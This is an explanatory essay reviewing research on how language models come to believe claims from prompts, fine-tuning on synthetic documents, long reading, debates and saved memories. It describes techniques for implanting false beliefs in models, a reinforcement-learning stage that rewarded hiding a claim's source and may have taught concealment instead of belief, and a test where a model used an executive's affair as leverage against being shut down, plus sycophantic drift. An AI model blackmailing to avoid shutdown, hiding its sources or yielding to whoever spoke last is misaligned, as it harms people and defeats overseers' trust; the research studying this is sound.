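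Training produced less consistent belief in the egregious claims. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as the error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. When shown the true and false descriptions side by side and asked which was more likely, neither the trained nor the prompted models tended to choose the egregious falsehoods. The best predictor of whether training would work was the probability the model had assigned to the false answer beforehand, which accounted for roughly 60% of the variation between claims on most measures.

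Belief in trained-in claims fell substantially under one kind of challenge, a simulated web search that returned the full true account. But the same search with a false account moved the untrained model about as far in the other direction. Of the places where Slocum and colleagues put such an account, the system prompt had the least effect and the web search the most. The finding that prompted claims are shallow is therefore partly a result about system prompts, and a model might believe the baking page more firmly if it appeared in a fake search result.

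### What the probes found

Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on activations to tell true statements from false ones, using 200 simple examples about whether something is a company, a plant, an artist and so on. They then applied it to statements about the implanted claims. A claim passed only if the probe both labelled the false version true and labelled the true version false.

Both prompted and trained-in claims usually passed the probe, except for the most egregious ones. This casts doubt on the probe as a test of belief, because the prompted model's activations looked like those of a model that believed the claim, yet a one-line warning could bring back the correct answer. The most likely explanation, I suspect, is that such a probe detects which answer fits the current context, and the warning changes that context. When the researchers added the warning and ran the probe again, its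 readings for prompted claims fell by more than those for trained-in claims.

They also ran a harder test, in which they trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 20 false claims and 20 true ones together, and added 20 topics on which they hadn't trained it. They then trained a new probe on 59 of the 60 topics and used it to classify statements about the remaining one. The probe could use any difference that separated planted falsehoods from truths. This worked for most of the claims, but failed for all the events from after the model's training data ends and for three of the five events from before.

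The difference the probe detected isn't necessarily disbelief. The generated documents used far more words of surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe seems to have relied partly on features related to how normal or unusual something is. A person might likewise store something surprising they learned differently from something everyone knows, yet believe both.

### One model for any claim

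Synthetic document fine-tuning needs a new round of training for every claim, which is inconvenient for researchers who want to see how a model behaves when it believes, for example, that nobody is testing it. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (November 2026), Sutradhar and Roger tried to train a single model to treat anything in a marked part of its prompt as known.

The researchers had Claude write about 10,000 false facts on 31 subjects, and several hundred documents for many of them. Each training example began with a tag containing one fact, followed by a document written as if that fact were true, and they trained the model to predict only the document. A model predicts such documents better if it treats the contents of the tag as true. The researchers included some true facts so that the model wouldn't learn to associate the tag with falsehood. They also included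 ordinary questions with an empty or irrelevant tag, so that the model would behave normally the rest of the time.

Then they put new facts in the tag. On simple questions about facts the model had never trained on, belief rose from 0.09 in the original model, Qwen3-8B, to 0.65 with 100 training facts and 0.86 with 10,000. Most of the gain came from the first 100 facts, and each tenfold increase after that added only about 0.1. This suggests that the model was mainly learning what the tag is for, which doesn't take thousands of examples.

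The model could also reason from the new facts. Given a tag stating that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, it answered that Apple would be 28 years old in 2023. It did nearly as well on questions about consequences and on rough estimates as models trained on one fact each, except for events after its training data ended.

Belief was lower for facts from other sources. Counting only answers that didn't mention the prompt, belief in false claims from two public collections rose from about 0.16 with 100 training facts to 0.6 with 4,000. By the same measure, belief in the researchers' own unseen facts rose from 0.54 to 0.76. So some of what the model learned was specific to the kind of fact that Claude writes.

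Belief was also weaker under pressure than in models trained on a single fact. In the push-back test, a user asks whether the model is sure, then says they have checked authoritative references that state the opposite. The original model maintained the false fact in 0.6% of conversations, and the newly trained one in 47%.

### Looking for the word "false"

A model can learn to act as if it believes something, so Sutradhar and Roger also applied the Jacobian lens, which uses a model's activations to identify the words it is disposed to produce. They counted how many of the lens's top ten words meant something like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese.

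Right after the tag, before any question, the original model averaged 0.534 such words for a false fact and 0.007 for a true one. This is a fairly clear case of a model taking in a statement without accepting it, since the model could hardly have marked the statement as false without working out what it meant. After training, the averages were 0.013 for a false fact and 0.010 for a true one. Models trained on a single false fact averaged 0.006 for that fact and 0.324 for other false ones, so fine-tuning on documents hadn't simply removed the response to false facts in general.

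The near-zero readings are consistent with the new model accepting what is in its tag, but also with it no longer checking whether the content is true. A model that had learned to play along fluently might not register "false" even if it didn't accept the content. Training also lowered the count for false statements elsewhere in the system prompt, from 1.74 to about 0.3, so the model became less critical of its prompt in general.

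If the readings tracked belief, the model should abandon facts with higher counts more easily when challenged. The newly trained model showed no such relation (the correlation was 0.03). The relation appeared only after a further stage of training (−0.37), which caused other problems.

### Training against the measure

The further stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model when it acted on the fact without naming the tag or the prompt as its source in its answer or written reasoning. Their main measure of belief counts answers that cite the prompt as failures, so the training rewarded almost exactly the behavior they were measuring.

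The scores improved; push-back, for instance, rose from 47% to 55%. But the researchers warn that the model may have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the fact any more than before, and that this makes their evaluations harder to trust. Their failed attempts support this warning. In one run with a faster learning rate, the model scored a perfect 1.0 after its reasoning had shrunk to almost nothing, which left little text that could reveal where a fact came from.

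Some answers pass the test too easily even without this training. In one example, the tag contained the claim that Mark Zuckerberg invented Python in 2015, and the question was how many years separated Facebook from Python "based on this account". The model reasoned that Python, "as per the given account", dated from 2015, and answered 11 years. The judge classified the answer as showing belief and not citing the prompt. But a person who knew that Python is older than Facebook would have given the same answer, because the question only required subtracting Facebook's founding year from the date in the tag.

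The researchers also tried the method on the sort of problem it was meant for, using a test in which a model working as an email assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut it down. The trained version of a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, used the affair as leverage in 13 of 120 runs. With a fact in the tag stating that the mailbox was a real company account, it did so in 8, which isn't a clear difference. Even without that fact, the model rarely remarked that it might be in a test, so there was little suspicion to remove. Sutradhar and Roger don't claim that the model believed what the tag stated about its own situation.

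### Knowing where a claim came from

If a model drops a prompted claim when challenged, both studies treat that as evidence that it didn't deeply believe the claim. But dropping a claim after learning that its source is bad doesn't show that the belief was shallow. If a friend tells you that the museum is shut on Tuesdays and then admits to making it up, you should stop believing it, even though you did believe it before.

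How far a page should move a reader depends on the reader's earlier view as well as the page:

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{page})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{page})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{page} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{page} \mid \text{false})}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a page is 30 times as likely to make a claim if the claim is true. A reader who thought there was a 0.1% chance that 450°F was the right baking temperature should raise that to about 3% after reading it on the page, and keep baking at 350°F. If the same reader gave a recent event a probability of 30%, reading about it on the page should raise that to about 93%. The reader trusts the page equally on both claims but accepts only the second, because it was more probable to begin with. If the reader then learns that the page is a hoax, equally likely to make either claim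 whether or not it is true, the factor of 30 becomes 1 and the probabilities return to 0.1% and 30%.

The warning about fine-tuning is also harder for a trained model to apply than for a prompted one. The prompted model has the odd claim about cakes in its context, while for the trained model the false claim could be anything it has learned. Slocum and colleagues found that models trained with their final recipe could seldom name the planted claim when asked what false information they had recently learned. Trained-in claims may therefore be robust partly because the model can't identify which of its beliefs the warning applies to.

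Training seems to implant claims largely regardless of their source. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every training document saying that it was fake and meant to make models believe something false. The models easily recognised such documents as untrustworthy when asked about them directly, but training on them still implanted all but the egregious claims about as well as before. Replacing the documents' invented experts with famous ones, or removing all signs of authority, also made little difference. In a prompt, however, a more authoritative presentation had a stronger effect on the model's beliefs. An odd result also supports this contrast between training and prompting. When a model had already been trained on an egregious claim, adding the claim to its system prompt reduced its belief, perhaps because stating the claim openly made the model suspicious.

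If so, the deeper belief is worse in one respect. Someone who has forgotten that a "fact" came from a satirical website will defend it more stubbornly than someone who remembers.

Source tracking can't excuse everything the prompted models did. In the debate about Kansas, the opponent mainly argued that it made no sense for the amendment's supporters to promise "reasonable restrictions" and then immediately introduce a six-week ban. This argument is weak because a campaign can promise moderation and deliver something stricter, but the prompted model still made concessions and ended by calling its own story "problematic". A careful reader would have dropped the claim because its source was poor or because she remembered the real result. The model mentioned neither reason, and seems mostly to have agreed with whoever spoke last.

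Testing true claims with the same challenges would help distinguish the two explanations. A model that weighs its sources should keep asserting a true, well-supported claim when a user only repeats "Are you sure?", but drop it when the user shows that the source is forged. A model that yields to pressure would drop the claim in both cases.

### When the prompt is right

When a model attributes a claim to its prompt, that is even weaker evidence that it disbelieves the claim. If a woman tells you that, according to the leaflet, she mustn't drive while taking her tablets, and then hands you the car keys, she believes the leaflet. Remembering where she read it makes her more careful and more useful to you.

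The measured rate of belief depends heavily on whether answers that cite the prompt count. In one comparison, the original Qwen3-8B acted on the fact in its tag in 30% of answers, but did so without citing the prompt in only 8%. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, Qwen3.6-27B acted on the fact in about 90% of answers, but did so without citing the prompt in at most 20%.

Sutradhar and Roger use the rule because they want a fact in the tag to work like one from ordinary training, and a model that writes "the provided facts state that" may be about to pretend. But the phrase alone doesn't show whether the model is pretending or citing its source. Slocum and colleagues came closer to separating the two by using scenarios where the false answer would be harmful. There, a model instructed to pretend used the false claim much less often than a model trained on it, at least for the plausible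 claims. Researchers could run the same test on a model that cites its prompt, to see whether it still acts on the claim when acting on it would hurt someone if it were false.

The rule looks strangest for events after a model's training data ends. One tag contained the claim that Tom Hanks had retired from acting in February 2026 to run a pottery business. Asked about his upcoming films, the trained model reasoned, "I remember that in February 2026, he announced his retirement", and made up a name and a town for the pottery studio. The rule counts this as a success, although the model couldn't have remembered the announcement. It would have failed if it had answered that, according to the information it had been given, Hanks had retired. Models often did give their source for recent events, so they scored lower on them.

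A model can also agree with a false claim about a recent event without having accepted what it was told. Slocum and colleagues chose real events that had made the news. These tended to be surprising, so in the false versions often nothing much happened. Without the added training, the model didn't know that Assad had fallen and already tended to favor the version in which he stayed in power. It also declined to answer about half of the direct questions about such events because the events happened after its training data ended.

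Most of the text people give a model is of this sort, except that it is usually true: this morning's news, the minutes of a meeting, an email about a change of venue. The model has no earlier view of these things to overcome. The lens readings give some reason to expect that it accepts such text as true, because the original model hardly ever marked true statements in its prompt as false, though it probably knew many of them already. We can therefore infer little from its resistance to the baking page about how it would treat the email. One could test this by giving it an email moving a meeting to Leeds, asking it to book the trains, and then mentioning that the email was meant for another company. A model that booked the trains and then cancelled them would be acting much as a sensible assistant would, but it might well score zero for belief under the rules of these two studies.

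## Long reading and long conversation

When an email makes a single claim, such as that a meeting has moved to Leeds, it is easy to check whether a model acts on it. The effect of a book of political philosophy is harder to check, because someone who took the book seriously might answer questions about rent control differently afterwards, even if the book never mentions it. In November 2025, Jiayi Geng and colleagues tested whether long texts and long conversations change the views that models express. They asked a model questions, had it debate, read or do research, and then asked the same questions again.

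Some accounts wrongly suggest that reading changed the model's weights. Geng's *The malleable mind* (AIhub, 2026) begins by saying that Grok 4 was "trained on" 80,000 words of conservative philosophy, but later makes clear that the effects appeared without any parameter updates. The books were only in the model's context, like the baking page.

### Debates, books and web searches

The debates were about moral dilemmas and borderline safety requests. In one dilemma, street artists want to hold a loud performance in a public square without the permits they need for amplified sound, because the permit office has a backlog. The model gave its view, then discussed the case for ten rounds with another model that took the opposite side. GPT-5's stated position shifted in 54.7% of cases, and its actions shifted in 40.6%.

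In other conversations, the second model had to use a particular technique. GPT-5's stated positions shifted in 72.7% of cases when the second model cited facts and in 65.7% when it appealed to empathy. Claude Sonnet 4's positions shifted much less, partly because it often refused the safety requests and then warned the second model that they might be harmful.

The reading test used 14 political works and 51 policy questions. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated answers on average. The study reports that 23.3% of its actions changed, but the results for the individual works average about 32%. The web research results average 23.3%. The table shows the percentage of answers and actions that changed after some of the works.

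| Work | GPT-5, stated | GPT-5, actions | Grok 4, stated | Grok 4, actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavelli, *The Prince* | 11.8 | 10.3 | 15.7 | 23.1 |
| Burke, *Reflections on the Revolution in France* | 2.0 | 12.8 | 19.6 | 30.8 |
| Scruton, *Conservatism* | 17.6 | 7.7 | 51.0 | 61.5 |
| Marx, *Capital*, Volume I | 9.8 | 12.8 | 27.5 | 23.1 |
| Rawls, *A Theory of Justice* | 2.0 | 5.1 | 15.7 | 15.4 |

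Conservative works generally had more effect than progressive ones. The models' answers were mostly progressive to begin with, so they had more room to shift in a conservative direction.

When the models researched the same works on the web instead, their stated answers changed less. Grok 4's average fell to about 10%. Geng and colleagues point out that research agents tend to collect short excerpts and summaries, partly because of copyright, so the models had much less of each book in context.

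### What counted as an action

To measure how the model acted after reading, the researchers gave it small jobs with software tools, where each choice stood for a political position. In one, it worked at a border checkpoint and had to approve or deny each applicant. It denied a French business traveller whose documents were missing, and a second model, the judge, counted this as support for stricter immigration controls. But an officer who wanted more open borders might also turn away someone without documents.

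For the moral dilemmas, an "action" could be just a written decision. The model had to imagine being the city official and say what it would do about the performance. One answer allowed the performance if the artists kept to a volume limit, finished early and provided marshals. The judge had to choose between two labels and counted this answer as support for the artists. The direct question told the model not to hedge. Some of the gap between stated views and actions may therefore arise because the action question left more room for compromise.

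The models' stated views also changed early in the conversations, while their actions took longer to change. After an initial stage, their views generally stayed stable even when the context became much longer.

The study doesn't establish why actions lagged. One possible reason is that a model that concedes in the second round can answer the direct question by repeating its concession, which is still in the context. The border job never mentions the debate and involves other considerations, such as rules about documents, so changing the model's decision there may take more discussion. Consistent with this, the choice of persuasion technique made a significant difference to what GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 said, but no detectable difference to what they did. If the models had been weighing the arguments and acting on them, one might expect the more effective arguments to change their actions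 more, although a comparison of two models could easily miss this.

### Arguments, agreement, imitation or chance

Some answers would have changed if the researchers had simply asked twice. If a model chooses one of two options with probability $p$ each time, two independent answers will differ with probability

$$2p(1-p)$$

For $p = 0.95$, this is 9.5%. For a dilemma on which the model is fairly undecided, with $p = 0.7$, it is 42%. The figure can't exceed 50%, so chance is a poor explanation for GPT-5's 72.7% after being given facts. Chance could explain much more of the roughly 10% of answers that GPT-5 changed after reading.

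The study's significance tests don't settle this, because they test whether the proportion of changed answers is above zero, and any randomness would put it there. The direction of the changes is more informative. After the progressive works, GPT-5 changed about 9.5% of its actions, but the net movement towards progressive actions was only 0.2 points. The changes almost cancelled out, which looks like noise. Grok 4's shift after the conservative works doesn't look like noise, because on a separate scale from 0 to 100, its answers moved by 54 points after Scruton and by about 1 point or less after every progressive work.

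*The Prince* is an unplanned control because, although the researchers classed it as conservative, it is a manual for Renaissance rulers and has little to do with cannabis or the minimum wage. It still changed 10 to 16% of the four commercial models' stated answers, and it changed more of GPT-5's answers than Burke's work did. The other 13 works were also political, so the study has no long neutral text, such as a gardening encyclopedia, to show how much any book would have changed the answers. Geng and colleagues also say that future studies should repeat the tests with more random seeds to capture the variability in the models' responses.

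Imitation could explain some of the larger shifts. The models had to summarise parts of each work that captured its "spirit" before they answered the policy questions. After writing a sympathetic summary of Scruton, a model might answer the questions in the same voice. Geng and colleagues tested whether specific passages were responsible by blanking out the sentences most closely related to each question. For Grok 4 and three conservative works, the shift was 90% both with the full text and with 200 such sentences blanked out. They conclude that the broader framing of the text matters more than information about the topic.

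That conclusion seems a little too strong. Grok 4's shift was also 90% when it received only the 50 most relevant sentences, so either part of the text was enough on its own to produce the effect. A reader who understood the author's outlook could also work out a conservative answer on a topic the book never discusses, and that would be a fairly sophisticated kind of uptake. Asking "What would Scruton say about this?" and "What do you think?" separately would help to show whether the model had adopted the outlook or merely recognised it.

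In the debates, a model may simply be agreeing with whoever is talking to it. Testing this would require an opponent who argues badly or only repeats "I disagree." *Persuasion Propagation* (Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2026) used roughly this kind of control with three small models. Without any persuasive technique, GPT-4.1 nano still switched its stance and kept the new one after eight unrelated exchanges 52% of the time. Appeals to authority raised this to 69%. Llama 3.1 8B switched 87% of the time without persuasion and less often with it. The procedure may explain some of this, because it asked agents to commit to the target stance even in matched neutral conversations.

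Jeong and colleagues then gave the agents unrelated work. After a persuasive conversation on a topic such as university tenure, agents spent an average of 96 seconds on a web research task, compared with 61 seconds after a neutral conversation. But agents with no earlier conversation took 83 seconds, so the neutral conversation had moved agents further from their normal behaviour than the persuasive one had. Agents also changed in broadly similar ways whether or not they had been persuaded.

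Even a short text can change a model's answer without giving any reason to change it. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, asked five open models to choose the cheapest product that met a list of requirements. The models first received a review of a product's packaging or some other feature not on the list. Praise for the wrong product raised the probability of choosing it by 19 points, and criticism raised it by 17. Mentioning the product mattered far more than what the review said about it. In another test, neutral text about working arrangements raised the models' preference for remote work by 8 points.

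Neutral text doesn't always have much effect. In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026), two models that process both pictures and text answered questions over four rounds. Their accuracy stayed close to 100% when researchers added neutral paragraphs, but dropped sharply after one persuasive paragraph of similar length. The models could already answer those questions correctly. A question about remote work has no right answer, which may be why models' answers to it are easier to change.

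So there is good evidence that the debates changed what models said and that the conservative books changed what Grok 4 said, but much weaker evidence that the models accepted the arguments.

### Traumatic stories and an anxiety questionnaire

If a long text can change a model's stated politics, an emotional one might change how the model describes its own state. Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues gave GPT-4 a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure how anxious people feel at a given moment (*Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, 2025). It has 20 items, such as "I am tense", each scored from 1 to 4, so totals run from 20 to 80.

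With no other text, GPT-4 averaged 30.8, which counts as little or no anxiety in a person. The researchers then put a first-person account of a traumatic experience, about 300 words long, before each item. The average rose to 67.8, well into the range for high anxiety. A story about military combat raised it the most, to 77.2. When a relaxation exercise followed the story, the average fell to 44.4. The most effective exercise was one that GPT-4 had written for chatbots.

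The study also had neutral controls. A text about legislatures with two chambers raised the score less than any of the traumatic stories did, and a vacuum cleaner manual reduced it less than any of the relaxation exercises did. The content of the stories therefore affected the score, beyond any effect of adding another 300 words.

The procedure makes it hard to describe the result as a change of mood, though. The researchers sent GPT-4 each of the 20 items in a separate request that included the story, so nothing carried over from one item to the next. A person who fills in the questionnaire after a car crash has a racing heart throughout, whereas GPT-4 started afresh on each item and still produced answers that fitted the same story.

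One explanation is that GPT-4 answered as the narrator would. The story was in the first person, and the instructions told the model to answer according to its "current state". If someone read a soldier's diary aloud and was then asked to complete the sentence "I am...", "tense" would be a natural answer. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) makes a similar criticism. Models learn from text that includes clinical textbooks, questionnaires and first-person reports, so they can extrapolate that anxiety scores rise after a trauma and fall after relaxation, without any process that resembles anxiety. The paper responds to a 2026 proposal by Wekenborg and colleagues to try out psychological treatments on language models before trials in people. If the scores only reflect what people have written about treatment, such a pilot could mislead the researchers running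 the trial that follows.

Ben-Zion and colleagues say that they use "state anxiety" metaphorically and that models can't experience emotions in a human way. They also write that GPT-4 is "negatively affected by emotional text", which goes beyond the metaphor.

Consistent answers don't show that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an earlier study in which Coda-Forno and colleagues reworded an anxiety questionnaire and shuffled its answer options. Six of 12 models gave acceptably reliable results. But researchers who examined personality tests found that models' answers didn't group into the traits that the same tests reveal in people.

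A higher questionnaire score shows that the story influenced the model's answers, and probably that the model took in some of its meaning, since it had to connect an account of an ambush to an item about feeling tense. To show a changed state, even in a modest, functional sense, researchers would need to find that the story affects tasks that don't invite the model to speak for the narrator. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that anxiety-inducing prompts increased biased answers, which is better evidence than the questionnaire, but a model writing as an anxious person might also reproduce that person's biases. Researchers could have the model rate the narrator, itself and an unrelated stranger after the same story. If all three scores rose, the story would be affecting the model's answers in general. If only the narrator's rose, the model would have understood the story and kept it separate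 from its description of itself.

### Drift in long conversations

Chatbot users often report that an assistant becomes more agreeable, or less like itself, as a conversation goes on. Researchers call this persona drift. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), a 2024 study found significant drift within eight rounds when Llama 2 70B talked to a copy of itself.

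*The Assistant Axis* (2026) looked for drift in the activations of three open models, along a direction that separates the usual assistant character from other roles. The activations most often moved away from the assistant end in conversations that were about philosophy or resembled therapy. They generally changed little in coding conversations, and in some writing conversations they started further away and moved back. In some of the philosophy and therapy-like conversations, they also started further from the assistant end, so the subject seems to matter as well as the length.

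Models aren't always stable in coding sessions, however. *ContextEcho* (2026) studied much longer sessions, one of which ran to 9,643 steps, and found drift in models from several companies. The drift mainly affected how the models described themselves and the tone they used. Some drifted almost at once, and one hardly drifted. When a session gets too long, the software replaces older material with a summary. Across 169 of these replacements, the average change in drift was close to zero. A one-sentence reminder of the assistant's intended manner undid most of the drift, so the long session probably hadn't altered the model in any deep way.

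Evidence from real users is harder to interpret. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) examined 449 sessions in which older adults talked to a voice assistant about their health, memory or social lives. About 10% of the assistant's turns strayed from its intended function, boundaries or procedure. In sessions on physical wellness, the rate rose from 3% at the start to 38% about two thirds of the way through, while in social sessions it never exceeded 11%.

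The rate of drift usually peaked in the later middle of a session. If the accumulated text alone caused the drift, the rate should have kept climbing to the end. Perhaps it peaked when people raised matters the assistant wasn't supposed to handle. Conversation lengths and topics were not randomly assigned to users. A cleaner test would ask the assistant the same question early and late in a conversation, and compare the results with those from a neutral conversation of equal length.

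### What a new conversation inherits

Closing a conversation removes its text from the context, so any drift should disappear too. But many assistants now save notes about their users, and these notes can carry an effect into the next conversation.

*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tests for this with 1,600 tasks. In an early chat, a user makes a claim, and the agent may accept it and write it into a profile file. In a later chat, the agent can't see the original conversation but can use the file. The paper calls it persistent sycophancy when the agent relies on the note. The note can make the claim harder to question than it was at first, because the file may contain only the conclusion, while the original chat might show that the user was guessing or that the agent had doubts.

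Notes can also affect answers they have no bearing on. *PersistBench* (2026) gives models stored memories of a user's strong opinions, then asks open-ended questions that don't request the user's point of view. Although nobody in the new conversation is pressing them to agree, models often mirror the opinions, or defer to a user whom the notes describe as an expert even when that user is clearly wrong.

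A model that recalls earlier sessions can look as if it has got to know the user. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that models with memory will accumulate beliefs and habits that change how they behave. In the comments, the writer Gwern Branwen concluded that ChatGPT's improved memory did not come from training a separate version of the model for each user. Users reported that ChatGPT either knew a detail from an earlier session or didn't know it at all, whereas training would probably have produced vaguer recall, with traces of many sessions mixed in. The reports fit better with software that searches old conversations, retrieves a few passages and adds a written summary of the user.

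On that account, ChatGPT's memory works like the saved note about baking cakes at 450°F, which put a claim back into the context without changing the model. Its effect is therefore fairly easy to test by deleting the note and asking again, or by swapping it for another person's. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) takes this approach, asking the same question with no profile, with the user's own profile, and with the profile of someone as different as possible. If a stranger's profile makes the model just as agreeable as the user's own, the model is responding to the presence of a profile, not its contents.

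## Reading a text compared with being trained on it

A saved note that recommends baking cakes at 450°F could affect every recipe an assistant writes for a year without changing the model's weights. In one sense, the model has not changed and only training could change it, because the weights are what a developer copies or publishes, and a fresh copy contains nothing from anyone's conversations.

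But a model's weights can change a lot with little effect on its answers. Developers often round a finished model's weights to save memory. They can do this because the answers stay almost the same, even though nearly all the weights change. So we learn little from the fact that a page altered a model's weights unless we also know how the model's behavior changed.

### What one training step leaves behind

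Training on a page begins with the same processing as a prompt. The training program then compares each prediction with the token that actually comes next, $x_t$, and calculates a loss:

$$\ell_t(W) = -\ln p_W(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}), \qquad W_{\text{new}} = W - \eta\, \nabla \ell_t(W)$$

The loss is high when the model gave the actual token a low probability. The second formula is one step of gradient descent, with step size $\eta$. (In practice, the program averages over many tokens before each step.)

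Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "Preheat the oven to" the model gives "350" a probability of 0.9 and "450" a probability of 0.1, and the page continues with "450". The model's last matrix has a row of weights for each token, and multiplying that row by the final vector $h$ gives the token's score. For these two rows, the step is

$$w_{450} \leftarrow w_{450} + 0.9\,\eta h, \qquad w_{350} \leftarrow w_{350} - 0.9\,\eta h$$

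If $\eta$ times the squared length of $h$ is 0.5, the score for "450" rises by 0.45 and the score for "350" falls by 0.45. The next time the model processes those words, it gives "450" a probability of about 21%, even if the page is no longer in its context.

The step also affects prompts that aren't about cakes. For a prompt with final vector $h'$, each score moves by $0.9\,\eta\,(h \cdot h')$. If $h'$ comes from a question about bread and $h \cdot h'$ is half of $h \cdot h$, the scores move half as far. The step changes the earlier layers too, and those effects are harder to trace.

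The loss doesn't depend on whether the page is true or who wrote it, and it doesn't measure understanding. If the model already predicted every token with certainty, the gradient would be zero and the page wouldn't change the model, however well the model understood it. A page of shuffled words would produce large updates because its tokens are hard to predict.

### Remembering a fact in one direction

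In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that models could learn a fact in training and still fail to use it in an obvious way. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they fine-tuned models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When they then gave a model the description, it was no more likely to supply the right name than a random word.

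This may be because the training loss for the sentence measures how well the model predicts the film from the name, but not the name from the film. A model with the sentence in its context doesn't have this problem, because attention can draw on both the name and the film when the model processes the question.

*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare in any collection of text. Models did much better on reversed questions when they were also trained on text in reverse order, with names kept intact. The prediction task also matters. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model that learns by filling in missing stretches of text, scored about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored zero.

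### The same material in context and in training

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared giving Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash material in its context with fine-tuning it on the same material. Much of the material used made-up words, so the model couldn't answer from what it already knew.

| Material | Test | Result |
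|---|---|---|
| 3,600 training examples about invented celebrities | Choose the name that fits a description | Almost perfect in context, close to zero after fine-tuning |
| 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" | Decide whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp | Better in context, by a smaller margin |
| 69 pairs of premises, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" | Draw the conclusion ("All troff are yomp") | Much better in context, though fine-tuning beat guessing |
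| 2,200 short articles about 110 kinds of animals and objects, with nonsense names | Reverse facts and combine them | Moderately better in context |

The fine-tuned model's score of almost zero on celebrities is worse than chance. Each question offered four names, so a model that had learned nothing would get about 25%, and the original model scored near that before fine-tuning. The training material included other celebrities whose names sometimes came at the end of a sentence, and the fine-tuned model always chose one of those names, whatever the description. So training had left a lasting change, but mainly in which names the model tended to produce.

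Fine-tuning did better on the articles, which described a whole system of categories modelled on real ones. "Gruds" might stand for dogs, for example, and "abmes" for mammals. Fine-tuned models did better than chance at reversing facts from these articles. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts helped. A model that has learned that birds include eagles may not be able to infer directly that eagles are birds, but learning that eagles have wings could help. Questions remained hard with either method when the articles gave only a category's parent and the model had to infer everything else about the category. Having the text in context barely helped with these questions.

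The researchers also tested a remedy in which a language model rephrased and reversed each training sentence. They also gave that model the whole training set and asked it to infer what followed from each document in light of the others. Adding these inferences to the training material raised the fine-tuned model's scores substantially, often above those of the model with the original text in context. The added sentences stated only what already followed from the originals, but in a form the model could retain from training.

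This may help explain why synthetic document fine-tuning worked better with varied documents than with paraphrases of one description. The varied documents probably already spelled out many of a claim's consequences.

The model with the text in context could consult it after seeing the question, as in an open-book exam, while the fine-tuned model could not. This is a real advantage of having a text in context, but it means the experiment doesn't isolate how well each method conveys meaning. Lampinen and colleagues also tested only one model, which is now old. Their results are still a good reason not to rank the two kinds of change by depth. Having the text in context left no lasting change, yet it let the model do more with the text than plain fine-tuning, which did change the model lastingly.

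### Whether training can take account of the source

The loss for a single page doesn't depend on the page's source, but the model may have learned from earlier training that some sources are more useful than others. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter model in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023).

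In one experiment, researchers replaced the names of famous people with aliases. Some training examples defined an alias, such as by stating that "xyz" means Cleopatra. Others were questions and answers about the alias, such as what xyz did. Every definition began with one of two tags, which were random strings of letters. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the second never did. The model could therefore predict the answers better by relying on the first tag's definitions and ignoring the second's.

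The researchers then trained the model on new definitions, some with each tag, and no questions. Nothing in this stage rewarded treating the tags differently, and the model learned to predict both sets of definitions equally well. Yet afterwards it answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The effect was small but consistent across 20 runs with different random choices. It was stronger in larger models and when the tags had been more consistently reliable or unreliable.

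However, when the researchers asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it did better on definitions with a third tag it had never seen before than on those with the reliable tag. They couldn't explain this result, and it weakens the case that the model had learned to trust the reliable tag.

This finding seems to conflict with the results of Slocum and colleagues, whose model adopted false claims from its training documents about equally well when every document opened with a notice that it was fake. But the model in the first experiment had been trained on questions for which the tag mattered. Slocum's model only had to predict the documents, and a document about baking at 450°F continues the same way whether or not a notice precedes it. The number of documents may also have overwhelmed a weak effect of the notice. One could test these explanations by first training a model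 on questions that it can answer only by ignoring documents with such a notice, and then repeating Slocum's experiment.

### Learning to love cats from numbers

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a model acquires a trait from text that doesn't mention the trait at all. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the usual design:

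1. A "teacher" model receives an instruction such as "You love owls."
2. The researchers ask it to continue lists of numbers, such as one that begins 192, 437, 362.
3. They discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers in the right format.
4. They fine-tune a "student", a copy of the original model, on the lists without the instruction about owls.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

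The student often names the animal the teacher favors. In one of Feng's experiments, with 25,800 lists from a teacher that favored cats, a student named cats 87% of the time.

That student had learned through a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model while its original weights stay fixed. When Feng and colleagues trained all the weights instead, the figure was only 3%. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had concluded from similar results, in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, that the effect is a quirk of such adapters (LoRA is the usual kind). That now looks wrong, because Feng and colleagues also found strong transfer when they trained all the weights, once they used 500,000 lists.

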